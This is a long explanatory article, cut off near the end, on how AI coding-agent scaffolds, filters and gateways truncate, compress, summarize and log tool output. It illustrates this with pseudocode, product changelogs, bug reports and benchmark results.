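# How agent scaffolds and gateways truncate and summarize tool output, and what this does to the record

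## What happens to a command's output before an AI agent reads it?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The model itself only writes text. The software, called a scaffold (or "harness" in many papers), runs the commands and tool calls in that text and passes the results back to the model. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way when they search a codebase, edit files, run tests and read the test output.

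A build or a full test run may print thousands of lines, of which the model needs perhaps three. Scaffolds therefore cut long output, filter it, or have a language model summarize it, and the agent works from the shortened version. Sometimes the missing lines include an error or a warning, and the log that a person checks later may contain the same shortened text or an even shorter version. Agent builders have to balance limits on how much text the model can read against the need to record what the tool actually reported.

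### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex runs the cycle. The scaffold assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with certain arguments, such as the shell tool with the command `cat README.md`. The scaffold runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool call.

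This takes very little code. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, is roughly 100 lines of Python around a single loop.

*From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) points out that a model can propose a tool call but cannot execute it. The model's only information about what a command did is therefore the text that the scaffold returns. If that text leaves out an error message, the model can detect the error only through another tool call.

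### What a command returns

A command-line program reports through three channels. Standard output carries its results. By convention, standard error carries error messages and warnings, and often progress reports. The exit status is a number the program returns when it ends, and zero conventionally means success. The exit status doesn't depend on what the program prints, so a compiler can print two hundred warnings and still exit with zero, and a script can fail without printing anything.

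Not all scaffolds keep standard output, standard error and the exit status separate. The sample program in Microsoft's *Use the shell tool with the Azure OpenAI Responses API* stores each in its own field and uses a fourth to record whether the command timed out. The sample code in Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the developer documentation for a shell tool that Claude models can request, merges standard error into standard output. This keeps error messages in the order they occurred but removes the label that marked them as errors. The code also returns no exit status, so the model has to infer from the text whether a command failed.

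Whether a command failed can be a matter of interpretation, even when its exit status is known. The search program `grep` returns 1 when it runs correctly but finds no match. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code lists the commands for which the scaffold accepts 1 as a valid result, including `grep`, `find` and `diff`. Claude Code treats a 1 from any other command as a failure, even from `pgrep`, which also returns 1 when it finds no match. This classification affects output length because Claude Code applies different rules to the output of failed and successful commands.

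### Why anyone shortens output

Models process text in tokens, pieces of text that average about four characters in English. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, including its reply. A long task can involve hundreds of tool calls, so even results of moderate length will eventually fill the window.

The second reason is that the scaffold sends the whole conversation at every call, so the model receives each tool result again on every later turn. Suppose a task takes *n* calls and a result of *r* tokens arrives between each call and the next. Call number *k* carries *k* − 1 earlier results, so all the calls together carry *r* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens of tool output. With 50 calls and 2,000 tokens per result, the tools produce 98,000 tokens, but the scaffold sends 2.45 million. Providers reduce the repeated computation with prompt caching, which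 reuses earlier work as long as the beginning of the prompt stays exactly the same. Bolin notes that with cache hits, the computation needed to run the model grows linearly with the length of the conversation rather than quadratically. But an old result still takes up room in the context window, and if the scaffold later shortens it, the cache is lost from that point on.

Irrelevant text may also make a model perform worse. This concern partly motivated SWE-agent, the system from which deliberately concise tool output largely descends. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024) argued that language models need their own interfaces, as human programmers do, and that feedback to them should be "informative but concise". The system's file viewer showed at most 100 lines at a time, with a count of the lines above and below. Its search commands returned at most 50 results. If a query matched more,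 the agent got no results, only a suggestion to search more narrowly.

They then removed these features one at a time and ran the agent, with GPT-4 Turbo as the model, on 300 software repair tasks. The full design solved 18.0% of them. The rate fell to 12.7% when the viewer showed whole files, and to 15.0% when the agent kept its full history of tool results instead of only the last five. The second difference is nine tasks, and both results come from a model that is now long out of date, so they are better evidence for why the practice began than for continuing it today.

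Good tool design can make truncation rare. *TurnCost* (2026) examined 56,164 tool results from 600 agent runs and found a truncation marker, a line indicating that text was removed, in only 0.92% of them. The typical result was about a hundredth of the size limit, which the paper attributes to SWE-agent's concise tools, not the limit.

### Truncation, compression and summarization

Three operations shorten an output, and they fail in different ways. In an invented example, a test run prints one line for each of 412 tests, and all of them pass except `test_refund`, which is in the middle.

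Truncation removes part of the output by a fixed rule of size and position, whatever the text says. A rule that keeps only the beginning might leave:

```
test_account PASSED
[411 lines removed]
```

Compression applies rules that depend on the kind of output, for example by dropping progress lines or merging repeats. A rule written for test runs might leave:

```
411 tests PASSED
test_refund FAILED: expected 20, got 0
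```

Summarization replaces the output with a shorter text written by a language model:

```
Nearly all tests passed. One refund test failed,
probably because of a rounding error.
```

The truncated version omits the failure, but every line of test output it contains is genuine, and the marker shows how much was removed. The compressed version keeps the failure because somebody anticipated what a failing test looks like; a line in an unexpected format might have been removed along with the passing tests. The summary mentions the failure but omits the numbers and adds a cause that the test run never printed. A reader who has only the summary cannot tell which parts came from the tool.

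### The path of one result

A command's output can be shortened at several points before it reaches the log, and the first is the command itself. Models often write commands such as `pytest | tail -n 20`. The vertical bar, called a pipe, sends the output of the test program `pytest` to `tail`, which keeps only the last 20 lines. The scaffold never receives the rest, so no scaffold setting can recover it. The pipe can also hide the exit status of `pytest`, because the bash shell by default returns the status of the last program in the chain, and `tail` succeeds even if the tests fail.

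Next the scaffold has to capture what the command prints and decide when to stop waiting. If the command ends by itself, the capture is complete. If it hangs until the scaffold's timeout, scaffolds differ in what they return. The guide to OpenAI's *Shell* tool tells developers to return any partial output and note the timeout. The sample code in the Anthropic documentation kills the command and returns only a message that it did not finish in time, so any partial output is lost. Claude Code normally moves the command to the background and gives the model the path of the file where the output continues to accumulate.

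A timeout report can be wrong. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, tested a scaffold he had built and found a mode in which a command with a three-second limit was reported as "timed out" but kept running and finished its work.

Some results then pass through a gateway, a service between agents and tool servers that forwards tool calls and can check, change and log them. Whether a result does so depends on where the tool runs. Codex, for instance, gives the model a shell tool that starts processes on the user's own machine. It also offers tools from outside servers, which it reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A call to an MCP server can go through a gateway, but a local shell command normally goes straight from the scaffold to the operating system and back. An organisation that keeps its records at the gateway will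 therefore have no entry for most of what a coding agent does in the shell, unless it has arranged for a tool server to run the commands.

The scaffold applies a size limit to the output. Some scaffolds truncate what exceeds it. Others save the full text in a spill file and give the model a preview and the file's path. Claude Code does this with long results from successful commands. In the hosted version of OpenAI's shell tool, where commands run on OpenAI's machines, the model sets a limit for each command. According to Xu and colleagues, the service then keeps the beginning and end of the output and marks the gap. The plain Claude API does not shorten tool results and rejects requests that are too large, so the developer has to shorten the results.

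The scaffold may also add text. When a command prints nothing, SWE-agent substitutes a message saying that the command ran successfully and produced no output, because an empty result can look like a malfunction. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the message depends on the absence of output, not the exit status, so a command that failed silently would presumably get the same message.

A result that reaches the model intact can still disappear later. Elision replaces old tool results in the conversation with short placeholders. SWE-agent reduces all but the last five results to one line each, and Joshi describes a variant that keeps a trace such as "ran X, exit 0, 40 lines". When the context window is nearly full, many scaffolds replace the older conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. Barbaste and colleagues found it in seven of the eleven agents they studied. In Codex,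 the replacement includes an encrypted item that a person reviewing the conversation cannot read.

Finally, the scaffold, the gateway, or both log some version of the result. Each may do this before or after any of the cuts described above, and may apply its own size limit.

### Produced, delivered and recorded output

One command can leave three different texts. The produced output is what the tool emitted, the delivered output is what the model received, and the recorded output is what the log contains. Two functions in the Anthropic documentation can easily make these differ. One cuts a long output to its first 100 lines before passing it to the model. The other, offered as an audit trail, logs the first 200 characters. If a developer uses both and a command prints 5,000 lines, the model receives 100 of them and the log contains a few at most.

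The record can also contain more than the model received in a given call. SWE-agent stores the full history of a run and, before each call, builds a reduced version of it to send to the model. A test failure may therefore be in the model's input at call 10 but not at call 20. A reviewer who finds the failure in the stored history cannot conclude that it was still in the input when the model wrote its final answer.

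Confusing one version of the output with another can produce false results. *SWE-bench*, a widely used test of coding agents, grades a proposed fix by running the project's tests and reading their log. The scaffold's truncation can remove the line that marks the start of the tests, and the grader would then treat a working fix as never applied. *Compress What You See, Not What You Say* (2026) therefore takes the log straight from the file system.

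*Harness or Model?* (2026) had the opposite problem, because its record was shorter than the text delivered to the agent. Its experiment compared a 100,000-byte limit on tool output with a 30,000-byte limit, but the archive kept only a 2,000-character preview of each result. Nobody could tell afterwards whether the lower limit had ever cut anything, and the paper reports the experiment as inconclusive.

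## How do scaffolds cut long output to size?

Truncation is the simplest way to make a result fit, because it requires no information about the command that produced the result. Products differ in which part they keep, where they cut, what unit they measure length in and whether they save the rest.

### Beginning, end or both

A prefix cut keeps the beginning of the output:

```
prefix_cut(text, limit):
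    if length(text) <= limit: return text
    removed = length(text) - limit
    return first `limit` characters of text
           + "[" + removed + " characters removed]"
```

The code editor Zed has a built-in agent whose shell tool originally kept only the beginning of long output. Zubiaga and Sloan, in *agent: Truncate bash tool output*, set a limit of 8,192 bytes, which leaves 8,109 for the command's output after the tool reserves room for its own messages. The tool tries to read one byte more than it can use, and if that byte arrives, the output is too long. The tool then reads the rest and discards it, because the operating system holds only a limited amount of unread output, and a program that fills this space has to wait until something reads it.

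Real output also arrives in pieces, which Zubiaga and Sloan's pseudocode doesn't handle. It fills its buffer with a single read, which may return only what a running program has printed so far. If a command prints one line, pauses and then prints more, the tool could lose everything after the first line. The result would have no truncation marker, because the tool received fewer bytes than its limit.

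A tail-only cut keeps the end:

```
tail_cut(text, limit):
    if length(text) <= limit: return text
    removed = length(text) - limit
    return "[" + removed + " characters removed]"
           + last `limit` characters of text
```

Sample agent code from Vercel, a web hosting company, keeps the last 5,000 characters of a command's standard output. Cursor, a code editor with an agent, introduced a similar rule for its terminal around January 2026. A user who had an agent review code changes by printing them to the terminal found a new line at the top of the output that read "Terminal output truncated: ~85KB dropped from beginning". In the forum thread *Terminal output truncated*, Cursor's staff said that they had added the limit to avoid performance problems and that no setting turned it off. The rule works poorly for code review because the agent gets only the last files in the list of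 changes.

Cursor's marker shows how much output was removed and from which end. Zed's message shows only the number of bytes kept, so the model can't determine how much is missing.

A head-and-tail cut divides the space between the two ends:

```
head_and_tail_cut(text, limit):
    if length(text) <= limit: return text
    head = limit / 2, rounded down
    tail = limit - head
    removed = length(text) - limit
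    return first `head` characters of text
           + "[" + removed + " characters removed]"
           + last `tail` characters of text
```

Each rule loses different errors, depending on where in its output a program reports them.

A scaffold that waits for the complete output before cutting it has to store all of it first. Codex avoids this by cutting while the text arrives. A change from around the beginning of January 2026, *feat: add head-tail buffer for unified_exec*, does so with two buffers of equal size. Reduced to single bytes, the procedure is:

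```
for each byte as it arrives:
    if head has room: add the byte to head
    else:
        add the byte to the end of tail
        if tail is now too long: drop its oldest byte
return head + tail
```

Codex's new buffer keeps the start and end of the output, while the one it replaced kept only the end. The new buffer does not mark where the two halves meet. In one of the tests that came with the change, a ten-byte buffer receives `0123456789a` and returns `012346789a`, with no sign that the 5 is missing. The code counts the bytes it drops, but in that version only the tests used the count. Codex then shortens the text again to fit a token limit. If this second cut also removes the middle, it will probably remove the join and put a marker there, but the marker's count will leave out the bytes the buffer had already dropped.

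### Cutting between lines and records

A cut at an exact position can fall inside a line, and what remains may look complete. If the output contains "finished in 1250 ms" and the cut falls after the second digit, the model reads "finished in 12". To prevent this, a scaffold can move the cut back to the last line break:

```
whole_line_cut(text, limit):
    if length(text) <= limit: return text
    part = first `limit` characters of text
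    if part contains a line break:
        part = part up to its last line break
    return part + truncation marker
```

Zed's tool cuts output at the last line break before the limit. If the first line is longer than the limit, there is no such break, so the tool cuts inside the line.

Very long lines are a problem of their own. Web developers often compress a JavaScript program into a single line, and a search that finds a match in such a file prints the whole line. A per-line cap prevents one line from using up the space:

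```
cap_lines(text, line_limit):
    for each line in text:
        if length(line) > line_limit:
            line = first `line_limit` characters of line + "..."
    return the lines joined together
```

The scaffold has to apply the cap on line length before the overall limit. Otherwise, a 400,000-character line near the top could push out all the other lines before the cap shortened it.

Cutting at line breaks helps little with JSON, a text format programs use to exchange structured data. A JSON document may be a single line, and its opening and closing brackets have to match. A prefix cut usually leaves some brackets open, so an ordinary parser rejects the entire document. A model can still read the fragment, but the fragment doesn't show which fields came later. Many services put the total number of items or a link to the next page after a long list, so a prefix cut removes them.

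The forum thread *Bug: Terminal stdout stream silently truncating JSON output* describes a case where Cursor's agent ran a command and the JSON output stopped after exactly 203 characters, although the same command printed all of it in an ordinary terminal. The problem disappeared when the user restarted Cursor, so it was more likely a fault than a deliberate limit.

Removing the middle can do more damage, because the two remaining pieces may fit together. In this invented example, a buffer that works like the one in Codex but holds only 25 bytes receives the results of two tests:

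```
received: [{"test":"a","ok":true},{"test":"b","ok":false}]
returned: [{"test":"a","ok":false}]
```

The returned text is valid JSON, but its content is wrong. Test *a* is shown as failed, although it passed, and test *b* is missing. A marker at the join would have made the JSON invalid, which is much safer. Real buffers are far larger, so the two pieces will rarely join this neatly, but it could happen with a long list of similar records.

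The remedy is to remove whole records. Ctxo's *response envelope* describes how an MCP server for code analysis does this with a limit of 8,192 bytes. The server finds the largest list in its response and searches for the greatest number of items that still fits:

```
record_cut(response, limit):
    if size(response) <= limit: return response
    low = 0
    high = number of items in the largest list
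    while low < high:
        middle = (low + high + 1) / 2, rounded down
        if size(response with the first `middle` items) <= limit:
            low = middle
        else:
            high = middle - 1
    return response with the first `low` items,
           marked as truncated
```

The binary search halves the range at each step, so a list of a thousand items needs about ten measurements. The shortened response is still valid JSON and includes a hint about what the agent could do next. But the server has to know which fields it may shorten. If a response has none, Ctxo returns all of it, whatever its size.

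This only works well if the most important items come first. SWE-agent's search commands return nothing when there are too many matches, which removes the need to choose which items to keep.

### Characters, bytes, lines and tokens

A limit in bytes or characters bounds the size of the text, unlike a limit in lines, which is easy to understand but allows lines of any length. Byte and character counts are the same for plain English text, but in UTF-8, the usual encoding, most Chinese characters take three bytes each, so Zed's limit of 8,192 bytes holds over 8,000 English letters or about 2,700 Chinese characters. A cut at a fixed number of bytes can also fall inside a character, so Zubiaga and Sloan wrote a helper function that moves the cut back to the nearest character boundary.

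The scaffold needs to limit tokens, but counting them exactly requires the model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, which the scaffold may not have. Many scaffolds therefore estimate the count. For results from any tool, Zubiaga and Sloan added a second limit of three bytes for every token in the model's context window. A 200,000-token window allows 600,000 bytes, or roughly 150,000 tokens of English. This stops a result that could never fit, but it doesn't help when the conversation already fills half the window, because the check ignores how much space is left.

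Claude Code limits results from MCP servers in both tokens and characters. Anthropic's documentation of November 2026 gives a default maximum of 25,000 tokens, which users can change. A separate limit of 50,000 characters applies to successful text results when the call finishes in the foreground, whatever the user's token setting. At four characters per token, 50,000 characters of English text is about 12,500 tokens, so the character limit takes effect well before the default token limit. The default token limit takes effect first only if the text averages fewer than two characters per token. Doubling the token limit therefore usually doesn't produce longer results.

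The author of an MCP server can raise a tool's character limit to as much as 500,000 characters by setting `anthropic/maxResultSizeChars` in the tool's description. Anthropic added this in version 2.1.91 for results that are necessarily large, such as database schemas and full project file lists. For text, the value also replaces the user's token limit, so the server's author can allow a single result of up to about 125,000 tokens.

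Earlier versions of Claude Code refused MCP results that were too long. Xpoz's *Claude Code: MCP tool exceeds maximum allowed tokens (25000)*, a help page from a company that runs an MCP server for social media data, reproduces the error for a response of 25,013 tokens, 13 over the limit. The model received none of the result, only advice to request less. Refusal avoids broken JSON and can't mislead the model about what the tool returned. But the agent has to repeat the call, and if the tool has no option for a smaller result, the agent can't get the data.

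### How Codex's limits changed

An early Codex rule drew the most complaints. Kellogg's November 2025 thread *codex truncated tool calls* relays a post by the programmer Mario Zechner. According to Zechner, Codex had since August been limiting the output of every shell command and MCP tool to 256 lines or 10 kilobytes. The model received only the first and last 128 lines.

The 10-kilobyte limit can cut output well before it reaches the 256-line limit. Ten kilobytes spread over 256 lines is 40 bytes per line, and many log lines are twice as long. At 80 bytes per line, the model would get only about 128 lines in total, half of what the line limit allows.

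Zechner blamed the rule for GPT-5 "going in circles" in Codex. Kellogg had seen the model request small parts of files unprompted, such as lines 10 to 20, and was less sure that the rule mattered much in practice. Neither measured the effect. Kellogg also said, apparently repeating someone else's account, that the limit was crude because OpenAI had not published the model's tokenizer and asking its servers to count the tokens took too long.

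OpenAI was already testing a different command tool, added in a 2025 change titled *Unified execution*, that could keep a command running between calls. It returned up to 128 KiB of output (a KiB is 1,024 bytes) and took line breaks into account when removing the middle. By the time the tool got its head-and-tail buffer, around January 2026, it also had a token limit that each call could set. Codex estimates the number of tokens, so it doesn't need the exact tokenizer. A later change, *Move exec command truncation into ExecCommandToolOutput*, stores the output's token count from before the cut alongside the limit.

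The model can therefore request more output when it is likely to need it. This is more flexible than a fixed number of lines, but the model has to set the limit before the output is available.

Codex has another cut at an earlier stage, where it combines standard output and standard error. The original code put standard output first and stopped at 1 MiB (1,048,576 bytes). A command that printed that much to standard output left no room for standard error at all. On 27 January 2026, Bediako, in *Fix: cap aggregated exec output consistently*, changed the division:

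```
combine(stdout, stderr, limit = 1 MiB):
    if length(stdout) + length(stderr) <= limit:
        return stdout + stderr
    share = min(length(stdout), limit / 3)
    err   = min(length(stderr), limit - share)
    spare = limit - share - err
    out   = share + min(spare, length(stdout) - share)
    return first `out` bytes of stdout
           + first `err` bytes of stderr
```

If a command prints 2 MiB each to standard output and standard error, Codex keeps 1 MiB in total, with one third (349,525 bytes) from standard output and two thirds (699,051 bytes) from standard error. If standard error has only 10,000 bytes, Codex keeps all of them and uses the remaining 1,038,576 bytes for standard output. Likewise, when standard output is short, Codex uses the leftover space for standard error.

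As the last line of the pseudocode shows, Codex keeps only the first bytes of each channel. Standard error gets twice as much space as standard output, but if it overflows, its final messages are lost and the function adds no marker. Few commands print more than 1 MiB, and the fix doesn't affect the rest.

Whatever the output's length, standard error comes after all of standard output, even if the program alternated between the two. If a head-and-tail cut later shortens the combined text, the end of standard output, where many test programs print their totals, is likely to be in the middle, where the cut removes text.

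### Spill files

All the rules so far discard text for good. With a spill file, the scaffold keeps all of it:

```
deliver(text, limit):
    if length(text) <= limit: return text
    save text in a new file
    return path of the file + preview of the text
```

The preview can be short because agents can search the file or read parts of it, though they may not do so. They need a tool that can open the file, and the file has to exist for as long as they might want it.

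With version 2.1.2, on 9 January 2026, Claude Code began saving large results from shell commands and other tools to disk instead of truncating them, according to its changelog (Anthropic, 2026). On 24 February, Anthropic lowered the general threshold for saving tool results from 100,000 characters to 50,000 to save space in the context window. This moved more text out of the conversation and into files, whereas lowering a truncation limit would have destroyed that text.

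Anthropic's *Tools reference* described separate limits for shell commands in September 2026. Claude Code writes a command's output to a working file while the command runs, and kills any command that prints more than 5 GB. What Claude Code does after the command ends depends on whether the command succeeded.

Claude Code passes up to roughly 30,000 characters of a successful command's output directly to the model. It saves longer output in a file of up to 64 MiB and gives the model the path and a short preview from the beginning. When a command fails, the limit is only about 10,000 characters. Claude Code cuts longer output to that size by keeping the beginning and end, and it gives the model no path. The model would therefore see all of a 29,000-character output if the command succeeded, but only about a third of it if the command failed.

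Users can adjust this with two settings. `BASH_MAX_OUTPUT_LENGTH` controls how much Claude Code reads back from the working file, 30,000 characters by default and 150,000 at most. Raising it only enlarges the portion from which Claude Code takes the excerpt for a failed command, and does not directly give the model more text. To give the model more of a successful result, users have to change `bashOutputMaxChars`, which goes up to 128,000. Both settings were still in Anthropic's documentation on 5 December 2026, with the same values.

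The excerpt for a failed command therefore comes from the portion that Claude Code reads back, which may be much less than the full output. If the command printed 500,000 characters and Claude Code reads the first 30,000, the "tail" in the excerpt comes from near the beginning. Anthropic doesn't specify which part Claude Code reads, so anyone who relies on seeing a program's last error message would need to test this with a long output.

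When the text of an error from an MCP server is longer than about 11,000 characters, Anthropic similarly keeps the first 5,000 and the last 5,000, with a marker giving the number removed.

Moving output into a file can also affect software that looks for it in the conversation. Claude Code links a session to any pull request (a proposed set of code changes) that the agent creates during it. In July 2026, Anthropic fixed a bug that omitted this link whenever the command that created the pull request printed more than 30,000 characters.

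According to Snowflake's *Cortex Code changelog* (2026), its coding agent also began in the autumn to save certain large results to a file instead of truncating them. In June, ebertn (2026) proposed in *agent: Offload oversized tool results to a temp file* that Zed save results above 64 KiB to a file, because large results could overflow the context window and stop the agent mid-task.

### The gap in Cursor's command-line program

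A spill file protects the output only if the scaffold starts saving at the same size at which it starts cutting. In mid-2026, Cursor's command-line program cut shell output at 20,000 characters but saved the full text only above 40,000. A user reported the problem in a version from 11 June, in *The 20k-40k character loss zone for the Shell tool*, and Cursor's staff confirmed it.

Because of this fault, a longer output could be safer than a shorter one. The agent permanently lost 19,000 characters from a 39,000-character result, but it lost nothing from a 41,000-character result because the file contained all of it. Test runs and builds often produce output in the affected range.

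Cursor's staff suggested sending the output to a file as part of the command and reading it from there:

```
your-command > /tmp/out.txt 2>&1
```

The last part sends standard error to the same file. This works, but the agent has to know about the problem before it runs the command. Afterwards it can only run the command again, which takes time and may print something different or repeat an action such as sending a message. The workaround also means that the scaffold receives only what the agent later reads from the file.

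When a user, charles, objected to Cursor's lower threshold in *20k command result limit is far too little*, the staff replied that long terminal output confuses agents and uses more tokens. That justifies giving the model only 20,000 characters, but not discarding the rest, which could be saved to a file without taking up space in the context window.

The table compares the output size at which several tools start cutting with the size at which the model gets access to a full copy. The last column gives the sizes at which an agent cannot recover the missing text without rerunning the command.

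| Tool and type of result | Cuts above | Gives access to full text above | Unrecoverable sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, successful command (September 2026) | 30,000 characters | 30,000 characters | above 64 MiB |
| Claude Code, failed command (September 2026) | 10,000 characters | never | above 10,000 characters |
| Cursor's command-line program (June 2026) | 20,000 characters | 40,000 characters | 20,000 to 40,000 characters |
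| Zed, original shell tool | 8,192 bytes | never | above 8,192 bytes |
| Zed, proposal of June 2026 | 64 KiB | 64 KiB | none |

Cursor's gap was a mistake, and its staff treated it as one, but Claude Code leaves a larger gap by design when a command fails. The full output is already in the working file when the command ends, so Claude Code could save a copy and give its path by adding only one line to the result. An agent that expects a command to fail with long output, as test suites often do, can use the same workaround as Cursor's users and send the output to its own file.

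## How do filters and language models shorten output instead of cutting it?

Filters and language models remove text based on its content, so they can shorten output much more than truncation does and still keep the error message.

### Rule-based compression

A filter first identifies the command, because the same line can be noise in one program's output and the result in another's. It then goes through the text line by line:

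```
filter(command, text):
    rule = the rule whose pattern matches `command`
    if there is none: return text
    for each line in text:
        if line matches a "keep" pattern: keep it
        else if line matches a "drop" pattern: drop it
        else if line repeats the last kept line:
            add 1 to that line's count
        else: apply the rule's default
    return the kept lines with their counts
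```

The default in the last branch determines what happens to lines the filter doesn't recognise. Keeping them makes the output a little too long when the noise is unfamiliar, but dropping them removes unfamiliar errors too. Dropping them also shortens the output more, which makes it tempting for test runs, where the agent usually needs only the failures.

RTK (Rust Token Killer) is an open-source tool that filters the output of more than 100 commands and works with Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and other coding agents. Its developers, rtk-ai, say it removes noise such as comments and boilerplate, groups similar items (errors by type, for instance), truncates, and merges repeated log lines into one line with a count. If 2 of 15 tests fail in a Rust project, RTK reduces more than 200 lines of output to about 20 that describe the failures. It replaces the 15 lines that `git push` prints with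 `ok main`.

RTK intercepts the output by changing the command. In Claude Code, a hook (a program that the scaffold runs before a tool call) turns `git status` into `rtk git status`. The model isn't shown this change and receives only the shorter result. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and searching files don't go through the shell, so RTK doesn't affect them.

rtk-ai estimates that RTK reduces command output in a 30-minute Claude Code session from 118,000 tokens to 23,900, or by about 80%. The largest estimated saving, 28,000 tokens, comes from reading files. Filtering is also riskiest there, because any line of a source file may be the one the agent has to change.

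By default, RTK saves the full output only when a command fails, and it gives the model the path. Claude Code, by contrast, provides its own spill files for successful commands but not for failed ones. RTK's default is better for debugging, but if a build succeeds and the filter drops a warning, the agent has to run the build again to see it, unless the user has set RTK to save everything.

### Filters that report a false success

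In *go build failure misreported as "Go build: Success"* (2026), a user of RTK ran `go build ./...` in an empty directory. The command failed with exit status 1 and an error about a missing module, but RTK returned "Go build: Success".

The filter looked for errors in the compiler's format, which has a file name, a line number and a message, and it handled an ordinary compile error correctly. The module error has a different format, so the filter found no match and treated that as success. This does more harm than truncation because RTK omitted the error and also added a statement that Go never printed.

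RTK did pass on the exit status of 1, so a scaffold that shows the status would give the model two contradictory signals. A scaffold that omits the status, as Anthropic's sample code does, would give the model only the false signal.

Other RTK filters have had the same fault. The filter for Go tests once reported "891 passed in 74 packages" although one package had not compiled, because Go reports build errors and failed tests in different fields and the filter counted only failed tests. The TypeScript filter printed "No errors found" when the `--pretty` option changed the format of the errors.

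A filter can also misidentify the command. Many projects run their tests through a task runner such as `just`, a program that stores commands under short names. RTK applies its rule for `just` to `just test`, keeping at most 50 lines whatever program the task runner starts. According to *TOML delegator filters (just/mise/task) truncate wrapped tool output, hiding test failures* (2026), this routinely removes the test totals and failure details.

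When `git push` or `git pull` failed, RTK printed the error but returned an exit status of zero, which signals success, according to *fix(git): propagate exit codes in push/pull/fetch/stash/worktree*. In a command such as `git pull && deploy`, the shell runs the second program only if the first returns zero, so with RTK in between, it would have deployed the old code after a failed pull.

A simple safeguard against the false successes is to return the original text when a command exits with a nonzero status but the filter finds no error. This wouldn't help with warnings from successful commands, because their exit status doesn't indicate that anything is missing.

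### GitHub's experiments with Copilot

In a benchmark test described in *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* (GitHub, 2026), GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, used more tokens and took longer on average with RTK than without it. Its success rate stayed about the same. RTK shortened some results, but when the missing text mattered, the model sometimes reopened the original or ran the command again. Each extra call included the whole conversation.

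GitHub says the result applies only to its own setup and workloads. The way RTK connects to Copilot's command-line program may partly explain the result. According to rtk-ai's documentation for version 0.28.2, RTK could not silently rewrite commands there. It refused the original command and suggested its own version, so the model had to make another call before anything ran. GitHub doesn't specify how it connected RTK, but if it used this method, some of the extra calls came from refused commands rather than missing text.

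GitHub then built its own compressor, modeled partly on RTK. GitHub had found in benchmark runs that output from installing, building, testing and linting (automatic checks for likely mistakes and poor style) was often repetitive. Source code and the output of arbitrary commands were more likely to contain something the agent needed.

Even so, the early versions removed too much. Agents solved fewer tasks. They also repeated work or read the saved originals, which raised the total cost. One early filter shortened the output of `git diff`, which lists changes to code line by line. GitHub removed that filter after agents reopened the original output to find the missing changes.

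The version that GitHub released follows three rules:

- It returns source code and arbitrary output unchanged. This includes the output of `cat`, `git diff`, `git show` and any script.
- It rearranges search results and file lists to take less space, but keeps every match.
- It shortens installation, build, test and progress output, and only if this saves a substantial amount.

When the compressor shortens output, it saves the original and gives the agent instructions for opening it. GitHub counted how often agents opened originals, reran commands, repeated searches or took extra turns, because if they did so often, it would mean that the compressor had removed something valuable.

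On benchmark tasks where the compressor shortened output, agents very rarely opened the originals, and GitHub detected no statistically significant drop in success. In a later controlled experiment with users, the average cost fell slightly according to the text of GitHub's post, and by 5.5% according to its chart. GitHub detected no material decline in the quality measures it tracked. In separate tests on code review, the compressor shortened the average prompt by about 5%.

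GitHub doesn't publish the number of tasks or a margin of error, so these tests could have missed a small drop in success. But the benchmarks had revealed problems in the earlier versions, which makes the final version's good result more credible.

Another of GitHub's changes saved tokens without removing any content. Copilot's file viewer had numbered every line, which only older editing tools needed. Removing the numbers cut the cost of running the model by about 5% on benchmarks and 3% for users, without making failed edits more common. The compressor saved less than twice as much as this change, which left the agent nothing to recover. Both savings are far below rtk-ai's 80%, mainly because GitHub measured the cost of using the agent, while rtk-ai estimated only the size of command output.

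### Replacing output with a count

OpenDev, an open-source coding agent for the terminal, removes much more than Copilot does. In Bui (2026), *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, its developer describes one-line summaries that give the size of most results and none of their content. Fixed rules produce these lines, not a language model:

| Result | What OpenDev keeps |
|---|---|
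| File contents | Number of lines and characters |
| Search results | Number of matches |
| Directory listing | Number of items |
| Command output of up to 100 characters | The full text |
| Longer command output | Number of lines, as in "Command executed (312 lines of output)" |
| Error | Type of error and up to 200 characters |

OpenDev puts a check mark before "Command executed", but the line doesn't show the command's results. A build that succeeds with 200 warnings gets the same line as one with no warnings, except for the count.

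The 200 characters for an error amount to two or three lines. That is usually enough to report a missing file, but not to hold most stack traces, the lists of function calls leading to an error that developers use to locate the fault. Bui accepts this loss to save space and has the scaffold add advice for common errors, such as rereading the file after a failed edit.

OpenDev saves any output longer than 8,000 characters to a file and gives the model the path and a 500-character preview. If the rules are applied literally, the model gets less information about a medium-length output than about a long one. It receives only a line count for a 5,000-character test log, but a preview and a file path for a 9,000-character log.

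It isn't clear when the summaries take effect. Bui writes that they replace results before the results enter the conversation. But an agent that received only "Read file (142 lines, 4,831 chars)" could not edit the file, and Bui also describes a later stage that shortens old results while keeping recent ones in full. The model presumably gets the full text of at least some results before the summary replaces it. If so, the summaries work like elision, and the model has had a chance to use the details they leave out.

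According to Bui, the output of a long test run could take up 30,000 tokens before summaries were introduced, and its summary usually takes fewer than 100. With summaries and saved files, the typical session length before the context window filled rose from 15–20 turns to 30–40. Bui gives no figures for how this affected the agent's success. Longer sessions don't necessarily mean more progress, since an agent also uses turns to fetch what a summary left out.

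### Rules written by a language model

RTK's errors arose where its developers had not anticipated a format. Ren, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Framework for Efficient Terminal Agents via Observational Context Compression*, try to avoid this by having a language model write new rules while the agent works. An ordinary program then applies the rules. One rule from their system, TACO, looks like this in simplified form:

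```
applies to:   commands that mention nginx or openssl
keep:         lines with "error:", "Failed", "Traceback",
              "server started"
drop:         lines with "Generating RSA private key",
              "Signature ok"
always keep:  the first 5 and last 10 lines
limit:        30 lines
```

The rules change as follows:

1. At the start of a task, TACO takes the 30 highest-ranked rules from a shared pool. The model selects the relevant ones, adapts them and adds others, and aims for three to seven in total.
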